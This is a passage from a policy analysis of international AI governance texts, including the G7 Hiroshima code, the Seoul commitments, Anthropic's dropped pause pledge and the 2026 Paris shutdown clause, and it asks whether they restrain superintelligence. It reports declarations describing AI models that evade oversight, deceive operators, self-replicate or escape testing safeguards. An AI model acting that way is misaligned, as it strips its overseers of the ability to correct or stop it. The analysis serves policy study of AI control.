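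AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the code as prohibiting harmful AI applications. But the code is voluntary and uses the verb "should", so it does not prohibit anything. The summary is also too narrow, because the code's sentence covers developing a system as well as applying it.

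Because the G7 sentence includes the word "develop", a company could act unacceptably under it inside its own laboratory, before anyone had used the system. The convention's clause on bans concerns only "uses" of AI. The G7 sentence joins safety, security and human rights with "and", so a lawyer might object that a risk has to threaten all three. That objection would rarely help the developer of a superintelligence, since a system that escaped human control and killed people would threaten them all.

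The sentence doesn't ban building superintelligence, because it only restricts the ways AI is developed. A company could answer any complaint by saying that it had found a safer way, and that answer would fail only if no safe way exists. If Yoshua Bengio is right that science must first find a safe design, every way of building superintelligence today poses substantial risks and so goes against the G7 text. This would amount to a moratorium until the science improves.

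A developer who believes its methods keep the risk small can read the same words and conclude that it may go ahead. The G7 did not define "substantial" or name anyone to settle the disagreement, so the outcome depends on the developer's own technical judgment about the risk.

The sentence is a conditional commitment only for companies that have accepted it. In the code itself, it is advice from governments to companies, but some companies have committed to the code. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations that do so and complete a public report appear under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. A frontier developer on that list has made at least a political commitment not to develop advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety. This is a loose conditional commitment, without the risk thresholds that companies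 agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to set.

### What the G7 asks companies to report

The G7 promised in the code to introduce tools for monitoring how organisations apply it. At the G7's request, the OECD developed a questionnaire for this purpose, tested it in the summer of 2024 and launched it in February 2025. It has 39 questions in seven sections (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). Companies answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes the answers.

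The questions in the original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, range from how an organisation defines "unreasonable risks" to whether it supports digital literacy. Others cover security, privacy, incident reports, watermarks and research on safety. None mentions loss of control, self-replication or models that train other models, although the code lists the last two as risks. A company could discuss these topics in its general answers on risk, but it could also answer every question in full without mentioning them.

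One question comes close to covering the decision to build a system. Organisations should describe how they test a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which implies that a system might fail and go no further. The OECD Principles contain no such implication. But the question doesn't cover what result would count as a failure or who would have the power to act on it. It also applies to a system that already exists, and no question covers a company's earlier decision to start a training run.

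Nobody routinely checks the answers for accuracy. The OECD secretariat confirms that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD repeats this in a note above its list of published reports, and adds that recognition under the brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

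The OECD can remove an organisation from the branded list if its report is inaccurate or its conduct does not match the report. This is the only sanction in the Hiroshima Process. Companies are judged against their own reports, so a developer that reported weak safeguards and then applied them would not be removed. The rules also do not say who should investigate, and there are no routine checks, so a false report would probably come to light only through a journalist, a rival or an employee.

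### What developers reported on loss of control

The first reports contain little on the subject. The OECD analysed twenty of them in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and its shorter summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten main findings, none of which is about loss of control. The closest finding is that organisations developing highly capable models have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger additional safeguards. The summary also mentions that a small number of organisations were exploring security concerns related to AGI.

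Capability thresholds could matter a great deal for superintelligence because they tie what a company may do to how capable its model has become. The OECD describes crossing a threshold as leading to more safeguards, but the summary doesn't cover whether a developer would stop if those safeguards proved inadequate.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how little a report by a leading developer can contain. Most of its answers refer readers to sections of the company's Transparency Hub, a separate website. When asked how it tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development, Anthropic answered with one sentence naming the relevant section. The report never mentions loss of control. It refers several times to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing risks from more capable models, and readers have to consult that document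 to learn when Anthropic would halt development.

A developer can have a detailed policy and still file a thin report, so this isn't evidence that the company had ignored the problem. But it does mean that the G7's reporting system, at least in its first round, did not gather the relevant promises where governments and the public could compare them. A company can also rewrite a linked page at any time, and readers of the old report would then find a different answer from the original one.

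Bogen, Kerry and their co-authors, mainly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found similar problems across the whole first round. They reviewed 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses from people working on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models, and ten mixed the two, which made the reports hard to compare.

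Most answers were general and hard to verify. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate measures they had in place from those they were planning or piloting. Companies described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would show whether it worked. This was partly due to the wording of the questions, many of which let a company confirm that it had a policy without explaining what the policy did.

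The review's findings on foundation model developers are the most relevant to superintelligence. Some developers described their institutions and procedures at length but were vague about how their policies work in practice, while others mainly supplied links. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they are best able to provide it. If so, the weakest reporting may come from the only companies in a position to build a superintelligence.

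Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and one co-author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the review appeared. Any bias from those connections would probably favour the companies, which makes the criticism more credible. The co-authors also see value in the process, because reporting helped some organisations find gaps in their own governance and G7 backing gives the framework a prominence that few other schemes have.

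Several of their recommendations would make the questionnaire more relevant to the decision to build. They propose that companies explain who has authority to decide in high-risk situations, how staff can escalate a concern, and how independent the safety teams are from commercial pressure. They also recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report outsiders have audited. Companies could publish new reports after a major change, such as a significant jump in capability, instead of on a fixed schedule. With this information, a reader could at least learn who inside a company would decide whether to train a superintelligence, though the decision would still be the company's.

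### The 2026 revision

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version has a simpler format, meant especially for small and medium-sized companies, and separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI. Bogen and colleagues report that, in the first round, business software providers whose customers control the data found questions about training data and model development less relevant to them.

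The revision also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision. This change has the clearest link to loss of control, because people's ability to interrupt a system matters more when it does more by itself. But the OECD presents the change as a way to keep up with technology, and its announcement mentions no new question about stopping a system or when a developer should hold back. The framework still follows the code's eleven actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have since filed new reports, which the OECD published on 2 October 2026.

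A day after the launch, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris and commended the revised framework. They recognised international efforts to spread it, and promised to start discussing how to make different methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare. The discussions are to include members of an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. This modest promise may be the most relevant in the declaration, because comparable assessments would help anyone who later had to judge whether a risk was "substantial".

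The ministers described a narrower set of risks than the code does. They named design flaws, cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They did not mention loss of control, self-replication or models training other models. A system that resisted correction would arguably have a design flaw, but the ministers did not say so. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks and devoted much of the declaration to helping small businesses adopt AI. The leaders had promised in 2023 to review the code, but the ministers announced no change to it.

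### The Evian summit

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI, which opens with the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models. The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further, including its effects on finance, productivity and jobs, and ask a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information and identify best practices. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima Process or any limit on development.

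The leaders were worried about banks and hacking, so they understandably turned to finance ministries and cyber experts. Neither group is responsible for deciding how capable AI should become, and the statement did not give them that responsibility.

The leaders also spent part of the last day with the heads of AI companies (Euronews, 2026). *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes this as the first such session at a G7 summit, with founders and chief executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The leaders and executives discussed access to frontier models and the dangers of AI for national security. Bitter also reports that the leaders agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, but the growth statement contains no such agreement.

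Access to American models had become urgent a few days earlier. Bitter writes that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national-security grounds, and that the company shut them down worldwide without notice. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes a narrower instruction from President Trump to block foreign nationals' access. Either way, governments that relied on American models learned that Washington could cut them off. The leaders at Evian discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced US systems.

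That episode is a better guide to who can stop a frontier model than the Hiroshima texts. The US government acted alone and within days. The code didn't empower it to do so or require it to consult the other six G7 members first. The government's order also concerned the availability of models that Anthropic had already built, and the scheme discussed afterwards was about sharing such models more widely.

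The executives brought their own proposal, under which companies and governments would set standards through a common framework. Brookings published an analysis advising the G7 to accept it with changes that would give governments and civil society a part in writing the standards and make them enforceable. Enforceable standards would go well beyond the Hiroshima code. They could include a rule on when a developer must not start training, but someone would have to propose it.

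## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments acknowledged that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The next two summits, in Paris and New Delhi, turned mainly to spreading AI and its benefits, and the New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk".

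The four summit declarations are soft law, and none of them mentions superintelligence.

### Bletchley: catastrophic harm and "issues of control"

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments including the United States and China said frontier AI could become dangerous through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. They added that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They wrote that the most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

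The Bletchley Declaration does not define "catastrophic". Human extinction would qualify, but the declaration doesn't mention it, and it names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. Still, a government that wants to raise loss of control at an international meeting can cite the declaration to show that the subject is legitimate.

The declaration's commitments are much milder than its description of the risks. Governments agreed to develop safety policies, which might differ by country, and to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and keep it up to date "as capabilities continue to increase". That phrase treats the growth of capabilities as something for governments to study, and nothing in the declaration suggests that they might slow or stop it.

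The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other measures. It encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, in particular to prevent misuse and control problems. It does not say what a developer should do if a system fails its tests.

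Critics of superintelligence could cite the opening paragraph, in which the governments affirmed that AI should be "designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe". Like the G7's "not acceptable" sentence, this would rule out superintelligence as long as there is no safe way to build it, but the governments again named nobody to judge whether a method is safe.

### Seoul: systems that evade oversight

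The Seoul summit produced three texts in two days. The leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), says the least about danger. It lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and mentions neither catastrophe nor control. The leaders "note" the companies' commitments, which is weaker than endorsing them.

Their ministers were far more specific the next day. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognises that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might do this by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by replicating and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission". Evaluators need to test for both capability and propensity, because a model may be able to deceive its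 operators without being inclined to.

The Seoul ministerial statement gives the clearest account of loss of control in the summit texts. The G7 had listed self-replication among the risks for companies to watch, but the Seoul ministers treated evading oversight as a severe risk, in the same part of the statement as help with chemical and biological weapons. They suggested safeguards "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight" and wanted more data on models that can act with a high degree of independence.

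The ministers described the role of governments in narrower terms. They recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models", which would not include a superintelligent system that a company kept for its own research. The sentences that follow, on outside evaluations and on thresholds, have no such limit, so the ministers may not have meant to leave internal models out. But a company could still cite the wording to oppose regulators' access to its laboratory.

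In the most ambitious part, the ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of designing, developing, deploying or using a frontier model would be severe without mitigation. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds, and said that these would apply to development as well as deployment.

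Even if the ministers had succeeded in setting thresholds, these would have determined when a model needed safeguards, but not when developers should stop. The day before, the companies had promised to set a second threshold, beyond which they would not build the model at all.

### The companies' promise

The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and four more companies joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". It also agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to explain which safeguards will keep its models within them. It must also set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold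 anyway. In the extreme case, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. As written, the commitment fits that description. If a company's thresholds covered loss of control, and it concluded that it had no reliable way to control a superintelligent system, it could not build the system without breaking its promise. This would be true even if it kept the system in-house, because the promise covers development.

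Much therefore depends on the thresholds, which each company sets itself. It should do so with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", a qualification the UK government repeated when it announced the commitments. The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so an American developer might consult the US government and a Chinese developer the Chinese government. No company is expected to consult the government of a country without a frontier developer, although an uncontrollable system could harm that country's people just as much.

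The thresholds should also be consistent with "relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". This clause adds little on superintelligence for now, since those agreements don't address it either. But if governments ever agreed on a limit for superintelligence, companies that had made the Seoul commitments would be expected to build it into their thresholds.

The promise depends on a system's risk, not its capability, and leaves open whether anyone should build superintelligence. A company could build a superintelligent system and keep its promise if the company itself judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold it had set. Other objections to superintelligence, such as that the public doesn't want it or that it would give its owner too much power, would count only if the company had chosen to define them as severe risks. If one company did stop, its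 competitors could continue under their own thresholds.

The introduction to the commitments also says that the companies' approaches to all of this "may evolve in the future", provided that they explain the changes publicly. The clause was sensible in 2024, when nobody knew how to write a good threshold, but it lets the companies revise the terms of the promise themselves.

### What became of the promise

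The companies had until the Paris summit to publish a safety framework containing their thresholds. In December 2025, ten months later, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed that twelve of the twenty had done so. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) had published nothing, so outsiders cannot check whether these six have respected any thresholds they have set. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on devices.

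*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

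The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is harsh, because those industries have had decades to learn from accidents.

Two of the detailed findings bear directly on the Seoul promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. For significant steps such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider", and Stelling and colleagues could not tell who makes the final decision. Nvidia's framework, for example, describes how a model with the highest risk score can go ahead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model needs a detailed assessment and the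 approval of an independent committee, such as Nvidia's own AI ethics committee.

Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so a company can call a dangerous model acceptable because a rival has released a similar one. If enough companies do this, standards fall without any of them openly breaking a promise.

Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' safeguards against loss of control remain "vastly underdeveloped" and that most frameworks describe open research directions instead. If a company had set a threshold for loss of control but had only a research programme for staying below it, taking the Seoul promise literally would mean holding back from superintelligence until the research succeeded.

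The thresholds have had some effect on less capable models. At least some of the time, developers have kept the milder half of their promise, which was to add more safeguards for more dangerous models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic, for instance, activated stricter protections that May, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons.

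Domestic law has also begun to incorporate the frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. A California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law may also discourage firm promises, since a court would have difficulty enforcing a company's statement that it "may consider" a pause.

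### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In it, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic removed that commitment from the third version, released on 24 February 2026, a few days after the New Delhi summit.

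Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal to other companies and to governments, but the tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. Governments had also shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth.

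Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

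*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. The second had a broader exception in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because a declaration would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

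Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises and use Anthropic as an excuse. On reflection, they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and they valued the new risk reports, which can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they add that the company still largely assesses its own work, and that by its own logic it should be pushing harder for regulation.

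The honesty helps anyone trying to predict what Anthropic will do, but it does not replace the pause. A company that reports an unacceptably high risk and then explains why it is going ahead is doing nearly the opposite of what the companies promised at Seoul.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, shows how this works for the capability most relevant to superintelligence. One threshold covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress. Once AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its own AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and a risk report with outside review. The policy recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic writes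 that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It promises to stay in line with them only where it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

Whether the company has broken its Seoul commitment is debatable. Its page *Voluntary commitments* still listed the Seoul text in July 2026, and the company explained its changes publicly, as that text requires. The answer depends on whether the "approaches" that "may evolve" include the promise to stop. If they do, every signatory can withdraw the promise by publishing its reasons.

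Anthropic also suggests in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. National regulation could provide this oversight, with different countries using similar standards of evidence. The shared thresholds that the Seoul ministers set out to develop would be part of such a system.

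### Paris: thresholds give way to access

The governments' statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 still contained no thresholds of any kind. Experts discussed the subject around the time of the summit, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website, reports that several participants found it hard to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold concerns how likely and how bad a harm is, while a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. Participants saw some agreement among developers, who often set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy.

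The Paris summit's declaration was titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Transformer's *Leaked* reported that a draft from late January "barely mentions AI risks" and quoted experts who called the draft a wasted opportunity. The final version was not much different. Its priorities are wider access to AI, openness and trust, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation.

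The participants in the Paris summit credited the first two summits with advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep working on was the risk to the integrity of information. The Paris statement is much weaker on safety than the one from Seoul, where ministers had written about models copying themselves without permission, and it gives developers no new reason to hesitate before training a more powerful system.

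### New Delhi: a declaration about adoption

A year later, the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi organised its declaration around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, science and economic growth. The first substantive section is about "democratizing AI resources", which means making computing power, connectivity and models affordable so that every country can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". The declaration treats AI development as a benefit that too few countries enjoy. Most of the world can reasonably make that complaint, since a few companies in a few countries build nearly all frontier models.

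The section on secure and trusted AI comes closest to discussing danger. In it, the participants wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". Those measures could include the Seoul commitments, though the declaration doesn't name them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the fairly short text, describing platforms, guidelines and principles on almost every theme.

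According to the preamble, the choices people make today "will shape the AI-enabled world that future generations will inherit". The text then calls for cooperation on the seven themes, but none of the choices it describes is about how capable AI should become.

The companies' promises changed in the same direction. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two voluntary commitments that frontier companies and Indian developers made at New Delhi. The companies would help produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, and they would work on testing models in more languages and cultural settings. Both commitments are worthwhile, and the second could improve safety for people whose languages developers tend to neglect. Neither includes a threshold or a point at which a company would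 stop.

In his opening speech, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks", Global Government Forum reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, also covered the danger, including developers' warning alerts. The participants still did not address the subject in the declaration.

### Counting the words

The table shows this change by comparing word counts in the first two declarations and the latest one. The counts cover the body of each text, excluding titles, headings and lists of countries. They include words inside names such as "AI Safety Summit". "Risks" and "risk-based" count as "risk", but "safe" does not count as "safety".

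| Declaration | Safety | Risk | Control | Catastrophic | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 12 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Paris statement falls between those from Seoul and New Delhi. It mentions safety a few times, partly when referring to the earlier summits, and uses none of the last three terms.

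The figures exaggerate some differences. The Seoul declaration is just over half as long as Bletchley's, so it uses "safety" slightly more often for its length. But three of its eight uses are in the names of a summit, a statement and the companies' commitments, so those three are weak evidence of what the leaders thought.

Counting words also misses the same idea expressed in other words. The Seoul ministerial statement describes models that deceive people, evade oversight and copy themselves, but it contains neither "control" nor "catastrophic". A count would make it appear to address loss of control less than the Bletchley declaration does, although it is more explicit. Similarly, the zeros for "superintelligence" miss the Bletchley declaration's use of "frontier AI", which would cover a superintelligent model too.

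How often a declaration mentions a topic does not show how much governments have agreed to do about it. The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "control" twice, but does not oblige anyone to keep AI under control in either sentence. The first names a problem, and the second encourages companies to be open about their plans for preventing it.

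## Leaders' declarations on keeping frontier AI under human control

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 did not contain the word "control". By that autumn, control had become the main theme of leaders' statements on AI. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries called for control of frontier models in September, and nine governments signed a declaration with AI companies in Paris in November. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at two summits, and Britain proposed an international agreement on keeping humans in charge.

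The September call and the Paris declaration are soft law and add to the twelve instruments listed earlier. The US–China talks produced short published outcomes, and the British plan is still a proposal. None of these leaders has settled whether anyone should build a system that people may be unable to control.

### The Call for Control

The office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, the day before President Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN General Assembly. The president of the European Commission also signed it. The United States, China and Britain did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

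The leaders said they were acting because capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They also cited warnings from leading scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The leaders named no company or incident, but they described things that models had already done, whereas governments at Bletchley and Seoul had mostly described possible future behaviour.

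The leaders concluded that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". "Must" is stronger than the "should" used in the OECD and G7 texts, but it creates no legal duty in this declaration.

The leaders then asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help and trusted evaluations. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution.

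The request asks companies for "mandatory" tests, but only a law can compel an unwilling company to test. Testing before deployment also comes too late for a system that a company trains and keeps for its own research. Shared incident reports may be more useful for deciding whether to build a more capable model, because repeated cases of models escaping their tests would be evidence of how well developers could control it.

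### An institution that could convene states

The institution proposed in the Call for Control would be able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is closer to a decision procedure than anything in the declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi. The Seoul ministers also wanted thresholds, but theirs would have determined when a model needed safeguards rather than when states should meet.

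If the institution existed and a company's new model crossed a threshold, verification would help the institution find out, and it would then convene the governments. The leaders did not propose what should happen next, including whether the company would have to stop training while the governments talked, whether a decision would need a majority or unanimity, and whether the governments could order anything. The UN Security Council can make binding decisions because the UN Charter gives it a voting rule and the authority to bind states. An institution that could only convene governments would have neither, so a meeting could end without a decision while the company kept training the model.

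Leaving the outcome open has some advantages. Governments that met after a threshold was crossed would have evidence about a real system, which they lack today, and countries that would never accept a ban in advance might agree to attend a meeting. But they would be negotiating just after one country's company had gained a lead, when its government had the most to lose from a pause. Requiring training to stop until the meeting ends would remove much of that problem, but the Call for Control doesn't require this.

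The level of the threshold would also matter. If governments met only once a system outperformed all humans, they would be discussing a superintelligence that already existed. With a lower threshold, such as AI that can do most of the work of AI researchers, they could meet earlier. Anthropic already uses a similar threshold in its policy. The leaders did not propose a level or name anyone to choose it.

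Even the institution is some way off, because the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" creating it.

### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

President Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November 2026, with some participants joining by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch foreign ministry published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This text is separate from the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The Dutch copy lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

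Governments and companies signed the same text, which they had not done for any earlier summit declaration. They presented it as building on the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, among others. Some clauses are worded much more strongly than others.

| Subject | Who acts | Key verb | What the clause involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | "are committed to" | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks |
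| Publication | All signatories | "agree" | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public repository |
| Safety standards | All signatories | "commit" | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Liability | Governments | "recognize the need" | Laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Disclosure | Developers | "commit" | Capabilities, limitations and known risks |
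| Shutdown | Developers | "commit" | Mechanisms to shut down models, including in training and internal use |
| Removed safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk that people strip the safeguards out of a model |
| Internal governance | Developers | "recognize", "are committed to working on" | Monitoring, red-teaming, protection for researchers who report problems, and independent oversight |
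| Incident reporting | All signatories | "recognize the value" | Shared incident categories and timely warnings |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | "commit" | Confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks |

In the declaration's opening sentence, the signatories affirm a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence that is safe, secure, useful, and widely available". They therefore assume that someone will build advanced AI, and the rest of the declaration is about doing so responsibly.

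The evaluation clause includes the phrase "loss of control", which the Bletchley and Seoul declarations did not use. It lists loss of control among the risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, alongside misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Common methods would let governments compare the results for different models, which the G7's digital ministers had only promised to discuss. But the signatories set no score at which development should stop.

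The clause on safety standards could become the most important one. It applies "across the model lifecycle", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. An authority could use it to limit superintelligence, for example by forbidding anyone to train a model above a certain capability without proving that people can stop it. The signatories would already have promised strict compliance with that rule. Until an authority writes such a standard, the clause places no limit on superintelligence, and authorities in different countries could write very different standards.

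Legal liability might also discourage a reckless developer, particularly as the signatories want it to cover cross-border harm. But liability works best for harm that a company can pay for afterwards, and no payment could make up for a permanent loss of control.

### A promise to be able to stop

The developers promised to have "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the model operations they control. They gave restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples. The promise also covers models still in training and models that a company uses only internally.

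Unlike the Seoul ministerial statement and the Call for Control, the Paris promise would apply to a company that trained a superintelligence but never released it. The promise is also more explicit than the OECD's Principle 1.4, which calls for ways to override or decommission AI systems "as appropriate".

The promise, however, covers only operations within the developer's control. If a model copied itself onto other people's computers, the promise would not apply to those copies. Companies cannot promise to switch off machines that belong to someone else, which is a good reason to decide what to do about a dangerous system before training it, while everything is still within the developer's control.

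The companies also promised only to have the mechanisms. They did not say when they would use them, who could order a shutdown, or how they would show that a shutdown would work on a system that tried to prevent it. In the Seoul commitments, the companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which they would not develop a model at all, but promised no specific means of stopping one. A company that kept both promises would have a reason to stop and a way to do it. The Paris signatories praised the Seoul commitments as groundwork but did not repeat the promise not to develop models beyond set thresholds, and Anthropic had already dropped its own firm commitment to pause.

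Most of the remaining clauses for developers are weaker. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company that already chooses its own evaluators could probably keep doing so. They acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", which alters a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They also said they would work on giving their internal governance clear responsibilities and independent oversight. This could help establish who inside a company may halt a training run, which Bogen and colleagues wanted companies to explain in their G7 reports.

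### Incident reports, whistleblowers and a critic

The signatories described rapid alert systems as "essential" but did not commit to reporting any particular incident. They recognised the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. Companies could share this information with governments or each other, and governments could share it among themselves. The signatories also recognised the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they did not agree to create one.

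The category of "AI control incidents" is still useful. Regulators need a shared definition of these incidents before they can count them, and that definition could later serve as the trigger for an institution like the one in the Call for Control.

Governments committed more firmly to protecting whistleblowers, who should be able to raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds without fear of retaliation. An employee who believed that a company was training a system it could not control would have a channel for reporting it. But even if an official confirmed that the employee was right, the declaration would give the official no basis for stopping the company.

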